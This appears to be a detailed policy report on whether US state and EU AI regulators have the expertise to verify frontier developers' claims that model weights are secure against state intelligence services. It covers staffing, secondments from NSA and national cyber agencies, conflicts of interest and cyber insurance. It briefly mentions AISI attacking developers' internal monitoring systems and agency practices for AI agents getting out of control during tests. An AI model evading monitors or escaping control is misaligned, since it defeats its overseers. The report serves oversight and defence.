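DIGIT has the most secure funding of the three bodies. Developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million must pay a pro rata share of its operating expenses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If DIGIT hired ten people at $300,000 each, including overheads, and six developers split the cost equally, each would pay $500,000 a year. That would not be a burden for developers of that size, so DIGIT's main constraints are the state's pay scales and the shortage of candidates.

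The Department of Financial Services has also regulated cybersecurity for nearly ten years. Its rules require banks and insurers to run security programmes, test them and report incidents within 72 hours, the deadline that the RAISE Act now sets for AI developers. There is no public count of the examiners who check this work. In 2021 the department published a report on how financial companies had responded to SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign that spread through a software update, so some of its staff have studied a state attack from the victims' side. With training in AI systems, they could probably carry out a good control audit, but they would not learn from supervising banks how to recognise a tampered chip or tell whether a foreign service had recruited a researcher.

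New York Attorney General Letitia James announced her AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) in November. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit's other subjects include consumer privacy, online scams, chatbots that talk to suicidal users, and intimate images. It is also supposed to give technical help to investigators across the office, but its size isn't public. With so many subjects to cover, the unit may spend very little time on the protection of model weights.

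California and New York also depend on the federal government to sponsor their staff for security clearances, and it opposes their laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in September a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states shouldn't dictate national policy. An agency such as NSA might still sponsor someone at DIGIT, but it would be helping to enforce a law that the federal government may challenge in court.

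### The EU

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against them. No other authority can enforce these rules, as Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, explains. The office has far more staff than its American counterparts:

| Date | Whole AI Office | Units that deal with developers |
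|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (plan) | 140 | Not published |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Not published |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not published |
| July 2026 | 145 | 72 |
| End of 2027, if the new posts go ahead | About 183 | About 110 |

The plan comes from Eunews (2024), the December 2024 figures from European Business Review, the mid-2025 figure from data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* and the autumn 2025 figure from Transformer. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that the regulation and compliance unit had 34 people and the AI safety unit 38 in July 2026. Other counts of the safety unit range from 36, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), to more than 40. The remaining four units work on subjects such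 as robotics and health care.

The EU AI Office took about two years to reach its planned 140 staff. In autumn 2025 it planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160, but the following July it still had only 145. Transformer put the office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the initial budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

### The 38 extra posts and the hiring rules

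The 38 extra staff that the EU announced in the summer of 2026 had not started work. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, said the AI Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. But Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed the posts, and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract jobs during 2027 and reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. Governments and the European Parliament agreed the budget on 11 November, according to EUbusiness' *Council and Parliament reach agreement on 2027 EU Budget* (2026). If the posts survived the negotiations, the first recruits could start early in 2027.

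To get one of these jobs, a candidate must:

- be a citizen of an EU country
- know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough for the job
- pass a standard computer-based test
- accept a first contract of one year, which the Commission can extend to six years in total

These rules exclude many of the people who know most about state attackers. A former GCHQ officer can't apply without also being a citizen of an EU country. A French or Dutch officer could apply but would have to leave a secure career for a contract that might end after a year. Transformer reports that the Commission is also under some pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. That makes little sense for this skill, because intelligence services differ greatly in size and only a few member states are likely to have many suitable people.

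The Commission knows it needs security staff. Its call for applicants mentions "model weight security", security auditing and red-teaming (authorized attacks that test defences), but only within one of ten specialties for technologists. The 40 jobs also have to cover lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. If half went to technologists, spread evenly across the specialties, two would go to security specialists. The call sets a minimum number of years of experience for lawyers but not for technologists, and it doesn't mention security clearances.

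### How many people in Brussels work on security

The safety unit has some security knowledge. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the European Parliament that the majority of the unit's more than 40 staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". She didn't say how many came from cybersecurity. If 20 to 30 of the staff are technical and a third to a half of those came from cybersecurity, the unit has about 7 to 15 people with that background.

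Probably only some of them work on protecting weights, because the office must also supervise the risk that models help people carry out cyberattacks, which requires staff who can test what a model can do. The unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute. These are strong appointments, but the recruits' backgrounds do not suggest experience of foreign intelligence services.

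A panel of 60 independent AI experts also supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, both come from AI research and policy. The Commission chooses members for their expertise in AI, so a specialist in chips or intelligence work would qualify only if they also had AI expertise.

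The office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is an Oxford professor who works on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. His knowledge of verification could be useful at SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, which calls for mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed. He would still need someone else to explain how an intelligence service might get around hardware that does work as designed.

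### How many staff the EU would need

The think tank Pour Demain made the most specific public estimate, recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 in the two units by the end of 2025.

The extra 38 would bring the two units to about 110 people, 50 short of Pour Demain's figure. They would then have to add about 17 a year to reach it by the end of 2030. They grew by roughly 40 in the 19 months to July 2026, so the target looks achievable. But according to a summary by the European Parliament, recent changes to the AI Act add to the office's work by making it responsible for many of the products that developers build on their own models. The changes also oblige the Commission to give the office adequate resources.

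Neither estimate gives a separate number for security staff, so an office of 160 could meet Pour Demain's target without employing anyone who has worked against a state attacker.

### The three bodies compared

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what | Cal OES collects reports; the Attorney General enforces; the Government Operations Agency designates assessors | DIGIT registers developers, collects reports and writes rules; ASSET leads enforcement | The AI Office supervises developers and can seek fines |
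| Posts | Proposed: 2 at Cal OES and 8 at the Department of Justice | One full-time employee at DIGIT in September 2026; size of ASSET not public | 72 in the two main units, with 38 more proposed |
| Money | About $2.8 million a year proposed for SB 53 | Large developers pay DIGIT's costs | €46.5 million for the whole office in 2025 |
| Backgrounds of named leaders | Emergency management | Compliance and economic law | Computer science and AI policy |
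| Nearest security staff | Cybersecurity Integration Center | Cyber examiners for banks and insurers | Perhaps 7 to 15 people in the safety unit |
| Known experience of top-tier state attackers | None | None | None |

"None" in the last row means that no such experience is public. People who have worked for an intelligence service often can't advertise it, so the oversight bodies may already employ one or two. The bodies could disclose the number without naming anyone, but none has done so.

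### What each could do with an SL4 claim

If a developer stated in its published safety framework that its unreleased weights meet SL4, all three bodies could read the claim, and an official with RAND's free report could work out within a day or two what it should mean.

The published version may contain little to check, though. New York's law lets developers redact details to protect cybersecurity, as long as they explain the redactions where possible and keep the full version for five years. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to ask for more. Cal OES has no comparable power, so in California the Attorney General would probably have to ask as part of an investigation. The AI Office can already demand documents and interview a developer's staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and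 how they had changed their security practices in response.

Good first questions don't require secret knowledge:

- Does the claim cover every copy of the weights, including those on rented computers?
- Which four independent layers protect them, and which would remain if an intruder controlled an administrator's account?
- Who tried to steal the weights, for how long, and what access did they start with?
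- What did the developer leave out of the test?

An official with no experience of state attacks may find it hard to judge a developer's answers. If the developer said that twelve testers had spent ten weeks trying to reach the model weights and failed, the official would probably record this as a good result. A former intelligence officer might ask why nobody had tried to get in through the contractor who services the cooling system, and would have some idea whether the developer's explanation was plausible.

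None of the three bodies could use its own staff to test a developer's claim that it can resist state attackers. The AI Office has the most relevant powers, since it can order an evaluation, appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. But these powers seem to have been written for examining models, and they probably do not cover a test attack on the developer's network. They would not let a Commission official enter a data centre in the United States, so a realistic test would need the developer's consent.

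The Commission also plans a European centre for evaluating AI models, due in 2027, whose work must cover cybersecurity. The centre would assess what models can do and how well developers limit the risks, according to the Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These assessments would help the office judge whether a model is dangerous in a hacker's hands, but would not directly show whether a hacker could steal it.

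California and New York might not learn that an SL4 claim had failed. Under both states' laws, theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. That definition would not require a developer to report that a foreign intelligence service had secretly copied a model and used it for research. The EU's Code of Practice has a much better rule, which treats the theft itself as a serious incident, but developers can report only the thefts they notice.

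Tips from employees could help all three oversight bodies. New York's Attorney General and the AI Office both have channels for whistleblowers at AI companies. If an employee reported a forgotten copy of a model's weights on an ordinary server, the official who received the tip could see that the developer's SL4 claim was false without knowing anything about intelligence work.

### Is it enough to choose and question experts?

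One could reasonably argue that these bodies don't need to employ former intelligence officers because they can consult outside experts, as judges do when they hear from doctors and question them in medical cases. The United States has perhaps 150 suitable people, so it would be wasteful for every regulator to hire its own team and leave it idle between assessments. Using outside experts might also solve the EU's citizenship problem, since the rule applies to staff and probably not to every contractor.

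The defence works well for claims about lower security levels. An SL3 claim mostly concerns criminals and ordinary insiders, and a regulator can use existing accreditation to find competent security firms and can read their reports without much help. A few good engineers could do this, and the AI Office almost certainly has them.

Hiring experts works less well for SL4 because officials can't check their qualifications and results the way a hospital can check a surgeon's. An official at DIGIT can't look up how often a former NSA officer broke into well-defended networks, and no exam tests that ability. References help only if the official can tell which experience is relevant. A candidate who spent fifteen years defending government email might look as impressive on paper as one who spent them stealing from foreign laboratories. Many of the best-known firms also do business with the developers.

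Checks on experts can also fail, as they did when the Cyber AB authorized assessment firms for the Pentagon without properly confirming that they had qualified staff. Cal OES's record with technical contractors is discouraging. In the 2018–19 budget, it expected a new emergency telephone system to take until 2022 and cost $132 million over five years, the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee reports. It has since spent $456.6 million, and completion is now expected in 2030. It paused the project after the first 23 call centres to switch over had trouble with lost or misrouted calls. The Legislature's budget analyst still couldn't tell whether the technology or the management was at fault. This is only one project in a different field, but Cal OES is a large agency, and the telephone system's failures were easier to see than a mistaken verdict on an SL4 claim would be.

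Officials would also have trouble when experts disagree. One assessor might give DIGIT 80 pages of evidence that a developer meets SL4, while another says she wouldn't accept the design but can't explain why without revealing secrets. In court, each side's lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses using questions suggested by their own experts, but DIGIT would have nobody to suggest questions. It would probably accept the first assessor's conclusion, because it could defend that decision in public.

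Someone also has to decide what the experts will examine. If the contract covers only the network, even an excellent assessor may never look at the people who repair the servers. An official who doesn't know how foreign intelligence services work may not notice the omission, and the developer has little reason to mention it.

So the defence is right that an oversight body needs few such people, but wrong that it needs none. Britain's nuclear regulator expects power-station operators that use contractors to remain "intelligent customers", with enough expertise of their own to specify the work and judge the result. Two people would probably be enough for each body, one with hands-on experience of state operations and one engineer who knows how AI developers run their systems. They could write the contract, interview the candidates and tell a good answer from an evasive one. A single expert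 would be cheaper, but nobody else in the office could challenge that person's judgment or take over if they left.

California proposed about $300,000 per post for SB 53, so two people would cost about $600,000 a year, almost exactly Cal OES's proposed budget for the whole law. A former intelligence officer might well cost more, but New York could charge the developers. California and New York could also share the same two people, because their laws are so similar. The EU would need to reserve only two of its 38 proposed posts, but it would have to recruit from its member states' intelligence services and offer something better than a one-year contract.

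## Borrowing experts from national cyber agencies

An oversight body that can't hire anyone with experience of state attackers could borrow someone who is still in government. By the same rough estimate that gave 150 available former insiders, 1,800 to 5,100 Americans now in government have hands-on experience of top-tier operations, so lending ten would take less than 1% of them. Borrowed experts stay on their home agency's payroll, so the oversight body doesn't have to compete with AI company salaries, and they return before their knowledge goes out of date. But the lending agency decides what the expert may say, and it has its own interests in AI developers.

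### Six ways to lend expertise

Lending can mean anything from an hour's briefing to an agency attacking the developer's network itself. For an American state regulator, the options look like this:

| Form | Legal basis | Clearance the regulator's staff need | What the regulator may repeat in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | The agency's general power to advise; for secrets, the 2010 order on clearing state officials | None if unclassified; otherwise usually Secret | Whatever the agency marks as releasable |
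| Written threat profile | The same | The same, plus approved storage for a classified version | The unclassified version, if the agency agrees |
| Review of the regulator's questions | The agency's general power to advise | None, if the agency gives no reasons for its changes | The questions, and any answers that aren't confidential |
| Secondment (a temporary loan of an employee) | Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 | None to work with the expert; a clearance to hear the secret reasons | Conclusions that the home agency has approved |
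| Joint team | A written agreement between the bodies | A clearance for everyone who sees secret material | The agreed joint report |
| Test by the agency | The developer's consent and a federal mandate for the work | A clearance to read the full findings | Usually a short statement of the result |

The lightest form of help is a briefing, and the NSA already offers companies something similar. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center is an unclassified hub where government and private experts exchange information about hacking threats, according to The Record. A briefing helps a regulator decide what to worry about but gives it little to show a developer. A written profile of one attacker is more useful because the regulator can give the unclassified version to a test team, much as Britain's CBEST tests draw on official intelligence.

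Having intelligence officers review the regulator's questions is probably the most useful arrangement for the effort involved. The regulator sends the agency its draft questions for a developer, and an officer adds some, deletes others and returns the list without explanation. If the officer adds a question about maintenance contractors, for example, the regulator's staff can ask it without a security clearance. The officer should also see the answers, so the regulator needs a legal right to share the developer's confidential replies with the agency.

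Under the 1970 act, a federal agency can second a career civilian employee to a state government for up to two years, and can extend the assignment by up to two more. The agency, the state and the employee must all agree, and the two governments negotiate who pays. Afterwards the employee must work for the federal government for at least as long as the assignment lasted. The act doesn't cover uniformed personnel, which rules out most of Cyber Command's operators. A secondee must keep the same secrets as a former insider, but can ask the home agency to release part of the reasoning behind a verdict.

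An SL3 claim rarely justifies any of this. For an SL4 claim, a question review and one secondee would fill the most serious gap in a regulator's knowledge. An SL5 claim probably requires a test by the agency itself, since few outsiders could imitate an OC5 attacker. The NSA has no general authority to break into American companies, so the developer would have to agree to the test.

### Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC

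Britain's AI Security Institute works unusually closely with the intelligence world. In February 2025 the government gave the institute its present name and a narrower focus on security, and said its work would build on the NCSC's expertise, SecurityInformed (2025) reported. The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, not counting policy and operations staff. Its job advertisement *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) calls it the world's largest team dedicated to understanding advanced AI risks and says it has direct lines to the Prime Minister's office.

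AISI's director, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. His *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) describes AISI's staff as "experts with direct experience of the frontiers of AI". For experience of espionage, the institute can turn to the NCSC. The two have worked together on at least one project, a pilot run by the government's cyber coordination centre. Teams used frontier models in hackathons to look for weaknesses in public government code, according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*.

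AISI isn't a regulator, though. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it mostly studies what models can do. AISI and its American counterpart have published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI has also attacked the monitoring systems that developers use internally, which is closer to a security assessment. It doesn't appear to have published a verdict on whether a developer could keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service.

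The law would allow the NCSC to help with such a verdict. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, as amended, GCHQ may advise organisations outside government, in Britain or abroad, on protecting information. That seems to cover advice to the EU AI Office. Staff time would be one obstacle. Another would be the US government's reaction, because most of the developers are American.

### CAISI, NSA and the federal task force

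The nearest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NSA's AI Security Center had become the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026). Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government has adopted the term even though some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate.

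CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, a joint team that tests AI models for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists NSA, CISA and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories among its first members in November 2024. Members contribute specialists and equipment, and run red-teaming exercises together. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. That month, NIST (2026) announced agreements with developers that support testing in classified settings, and said developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

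This joint team combines AI testers, network attackers and engineers who protect nuclear weapons, which looks like an excellent mix for a regulator to copy. But it has no state members, and its purpose is to find out what models can do. CAISI's recent work with outside companies has a similar focus. The first benchmark from its partnership with the company Scale covers the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

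CAISI has also lost influence to NSA. In May 2026 the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The resulting order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and lets NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

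In late June, after reports that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test findings, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials asking them to let it publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In August the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework, but it released neither the document nor the measures it would use, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The agencies still publish some joint work, such as the ten practices that NSA, CAISI and CISA issued in October for handling incidents in which AI agents get out of control during tests.

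A separate June directive is much more relevant to stolen weights. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave NSA's AI Security Center and several departments 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, running joint red-team exercises, helping to vet staff, and improving physical and digital protection for data centres. This help covers most of what an SL4 assessment needs, but all of it goes to the developers.

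A regulator can still use these partnerships by asking a developer whether it has joined, what the agencies tested and whether anything remains unfixed. The developer may be unable to describe the findings, but it could ask NSA to confirm to the regulator that a test took place and say how much it covered. A developer that claims SL5 but has turned down free help from NSA should have to explain why.

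The NSA may not have many people to spare. After the agency's staff cuts in 2025, Nextgov/FCW reported that more could follow because the Pentagon wanted to trim its budget by about 8% a year for five years.

### ENISA, national agencies and the EU AI Office

The EU already has a good legal route for secondments. Under the European Commission's rules on seconded national experts, a national agency can lend an employee to the Commission, normally for up to four years. The agency keeps paying the salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. This would suit an engineer at Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI far better than resigning for the one-year contract that the AI Office advertises. The engineer could also keep a national clearance, though the home agency would still control what the engineer could tell the AI Office.

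The AI Office's obvious first choice is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which has a permanent seat on the AI Act's advisory forum. ENISA helps governments coordinate and publishes reports on threats. It doesn't run intelligence operations, so it depends heavily on what national agencies choose to share about state attackers' current methods. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the AI Office can only ask them for intelligence officers. There appears to be no public agreement for ENISA or a national agency to lend the Office people to judge developers' defences.

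### Can an American state borrow from Washington?

The law allows a US state regulator to borrow experts from national cyber agencies. In practice, a state regulator in late 2026 can probably get unclassified advice, but is unlikely to get an NSA secondee or an NSA test. A secondment or test needs the consent of federal officials, whose administration is trying to limit state AI laws.

The Attorney General set up a team for that purpose in January, according to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department joined the developer xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, as reported in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). States have kept legislating anyway, as the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes. California has authorised up to $25 million for its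 legal fights with the federal government on all subjects, of which $19.2 million has been received so far, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report* (2026).

A narrow request might succeed. The department's complaint that Colorado's law forced companies to build "woke" ideology into their products had nothing to do with espionage. The June executive order makes it federal policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. A state that asked for help with ten questions about foreign theft would be offering to advance that policy, so it would have a better chance than one that asked for help enforcing the RAISE Act.

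CISA would be the natural lender, since part of its job is to help states. But it is still rebuilding after staff cuts and has gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). The June order tells CISA to help state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, but these are for protecting the authorities' own systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it is unclear how the government will pay for them.

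A state's own National Guard is probably the best place to borrow experts without going through the federal government. The governor commands the Guard unless the president calls it into federal service, and some of its cyber specialists have worked on federal missions. California's Military Department already tests the networks of state agencies. The Government Operations Agency could ask the department for two people to review the criteria for IVOs before May 2027. These reviewers would need federal permission to use anything classified. Many of the Guard's cyber specialists also have civilian jobs in technology, so the agency would have to check the reviewers for ties to developers.

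States can also pool their expertise. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for developers' confidential safety reports. Sharing the reports would let one good reviewer serve several states, which would help because 75% of state technology officials surveyed called insufficient staffing a major challenge, according to StateScoop. But it wouldn't add knowledge of intelligence services that none of the states has.

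A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which could make federal help easier for states to get. But the bill would also override state AI laws, which could make that help less useful to them.

### An agency that also attacks

NSA protects national security systems and breaks into foreign ones, and its director also leads Cyber Command. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), Rudd promised a "strategic balance" between his roles. Matishak reports that Senator Mark Warner has defended the joint leadership because it helps NSA and Cyber Command coordinate. A regulator might worry about that closeness. If NSA relies on a firewall flaw to spy on a foreign ministry, and an American developer uses the same firewall, an NSA expert has a reason not to disclose the flaw.

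There are precedents. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen its code for exploiting the flaw. In 2017 the stolen code helped the WannaCry attack spread around the world. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a method for generating random numbers that NIST had adopted as a standard. NIST later withdrew the method.

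The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw, but it is mostly secret, so a regulator can't rely on it much. A better protection is to use the lending agency mainly where its silence about a flaw would do little harm. This is the case for software if the assessor already assumes that every exposed program has a flaw. Hardware is harder, because nobody can design a system on the assumption that every chip is compromised. If NSA vouches for a chip, the regulator should get a second opinion from a national laboratory or a purely defensive agency such as the BSI.

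### An agency that is also a customer

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

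An agency that wants a developer's next model has a reason to be lenient. But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses, and Anthropic sued. A reader of an NSA verdict on Anthropic couldn't tell whether it was likely to be too lenient or too harsh. Europe has conflicts of interest too, since a French officer lent to the AI Office might be judging American competitors of Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

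The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The proposal concerns tests of models, but the same centres could help judge a developer's security. Using them would reduce the risk of leniency towards a developer, but it would do little to prevent pressure from the Pentagon, because they depend on the Defense Department's money.

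The conflict of interest matters much less for lighter forms of help. An NSA officer who describes how a foreign service recruits technicians has little chance to favour one developer over another. The regulator should therefore draw freely on the agencies' knowledge of attackers but judge the developer itself.

### Secret findings and public penalties

If NSA tests a developer's network, reaches the weights through the staff badge system, and classifies the method, New York's Attorney General can't explain to a court how the attack worked, and the developer can't answer an accusation it isn't allowed to read. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute has similarly objected that, under the federal scheme, NSA decides which models to cover using a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

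The objection is right about the secret finding itself, but a regulator can use the finding as a lead. It could demand the badge system's records and send an ordinary security firm to examine the system. Any penalty would rest on what that firm found, which the developer could challenge. In a similar case, the Federal Communications Commission revoked China Telecom's right to operate in the United States in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the decision on the unclassified evidence.

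Sometimes only the secret method will work, and then the regulator can't fairly impose a public penalty. NSA could still tell the developer's cleared staff what to fix. The regulator would lose a case but the weights would be safer, which is a reasonable trade if the developer fixes the problem and NSA confirms it.

### What a loan agreement should say

The agreement also has to cover information that passes from the developer to the agency. After a year of working with a developer's security files, a secondee returns to an intelligence agency knowing where that developer is weak. The federal framework for testing models already requires protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and permitted use, and secondments need the same protections.

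| Point | Suggested terms |
|---|---|
| Length | One to two years for a secondee, with a few weeks' overlap with the successor. For a question review, a fixed number of days and a second round once the developer has answered. |
| Return rights | A job at the same grade and with the same access. The home agency gives 60 days' notice of a recall except in an emergency, and may not use the expert's verdict in a performance review. |
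| Access | A list of the files, sites and systems the expert may see. The expert takes nothing about the developer's defences back to the home agency without the developer's written consent. |
| Publication | The home agency has 30 days to review a draft and may remove only classified material. The regulator may always publish that the loan took place, what the expert examined, and whether the agency removed anything that affected the conclusion. |
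| Conflicts | The agency declares what it buys from the developer, any partnership and any dispute. The expert owns no shares in a frontier developer, doesn't discuss jobs with one during the loan, and doesn't assess anything the agency helped design. |

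## Cyber insurers as judges of resistance to state attackers

Cyber insurers mostly don't stand to lose money when a foreign state steals a model's weights, because many policies exclude some or all state attacks and few pay for the value of a stolen model. If they did, they would be attractive judges of an SL4 claim. An insurer that misjudges a customer's security usually has to pay for the break-in, whereas an expert on loan from the NSA draws the same salary whether or not the verdict is right. Insurers also assess thousands of companies a year, far more than any oversight body will.

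### How an insurer prices cyber risk

A company that wants cyber insurance fills in a questionnaire about its security, including its backups, two-step logins and how quickly it installs software updates. The insurer scans the company's internet-facing computers for known weaknesses and looks at past claims by the applicant and by similar companies. It then sets a premium and a limit, which is the most it will pay.

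Suppose companies similar to an applicant each have a 2% chance per year of making a claim, and the average claim is $5 million. The expected cost of insuring the applicant is then $100,000 a year. Cyber insurers were paying out about 65% of their premiums in claims at the end of 2021, according to Moody's figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive. An insurer aiming for that ratio would charge about $154,000 a year. The insurer raises or lowers the 2% estimate based on the applicant's answers to a questionnaire, and may reject the application if the answers are bad.

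The evidence that insurers can judge security well is thin. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, read the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Many formulas set a flat rate or relied mainly on the customer's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones used answers about security. *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the broker Marsh McLennan, compared customers' questionnaires with their claims. Companies that systematically switched off unneeded features and tightened default settings were less than a fifth as likely to suffer a successful attack. Some answers therefore seem to predict losses, though Marsh earns money from selling insurance, and careful companies differ from careless ones in many other ways.

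Insurers can apparently be badly wrong about a whole class of attack. Average cyber insurance rates rose 133% in the last quarter of 2021, according to Cybersecurity Dive, after a wave of ransomware whose risk insurers had underpriced. They corrected the mistake within a couple of years because ransomware victims notice the attack and file claims.

Thefts by intelligence services give insurers almost no such feedback, because most stay secret and there are so few frontier developers that an insurer covering all of them might wait decades for a useful number of claims. Insurers can't scan an isolated network from the internet, and a standard questionnaire doesn't cover whether a foreign service has recruited the person who approves copies of the weights.

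### The NotPetya disputes

Insurers learned how much a state attack could cost them in June 2017, when malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies in at least 64 countries. It looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. Western governments blamed Russia. The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* puts the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

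The drug company Merck had one of the largest claims. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of its machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to the appeal ruling, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023). Merck's 26 property insurance policies covered damage to data, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still disputing $699 million.

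The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government act showing ill will. The appeal judges disagreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action and didn't cover an attack on a civilian accounting firm, whoever had launched it. The trial judge had also ruled against the insurers, pointing out that they knew about state cyberattacks and had done nothing to change the wording. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the state's supreme court agreed to hear a further appeal, but the parties settled on confidential terms.

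Mondelez, the maker of Oreo cookies, lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops. It sued Zurich for more than $100 million, and that case also settled confidentially, in 2022, near the end of the trial. Neither case produced a final ruling from a state's highest court, but insurers could see that they needed clearer wording.

The Merck judges also quoted an older decision, according to which insurers exclude war because it is "impossible to evaluate the risks". By that reasoning, an insurer that excludes state attacks admits that it can't judge the risk of them.

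### The clauses Lloyd's required

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where groups of underwriters called syndicates sell insurance, including a large share of the world's cyber cover. In August 2022 it ordered syndicates to put a state-backed attack exclusion (a clause under which the insurer doesn't pay for some cyberattacks attributed to a state) into every standalone cyber policy starting or renewing from 31 March 2023. Lloyd's was worried that a single attack could hit thousands of customers at once. According to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, the clause must exclude losses from war and from state attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security, and must set out how the parties will attribute an attack to a state.

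Ordinary espionage isn't on that list. Whether a policy covers it depends on which exclusion wording the insurer chose. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), the underwriters' trade body, published four, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* to *No. 4*, and the current versions all date from January 2023. The last column of the table assumes that a foreign intelligence service secretly copies weights from an American data centre, outside any war and without major harm to national security.

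| Model clause | State attacks it excludes | Does the clause leave the theft covered? |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | All of them | No |
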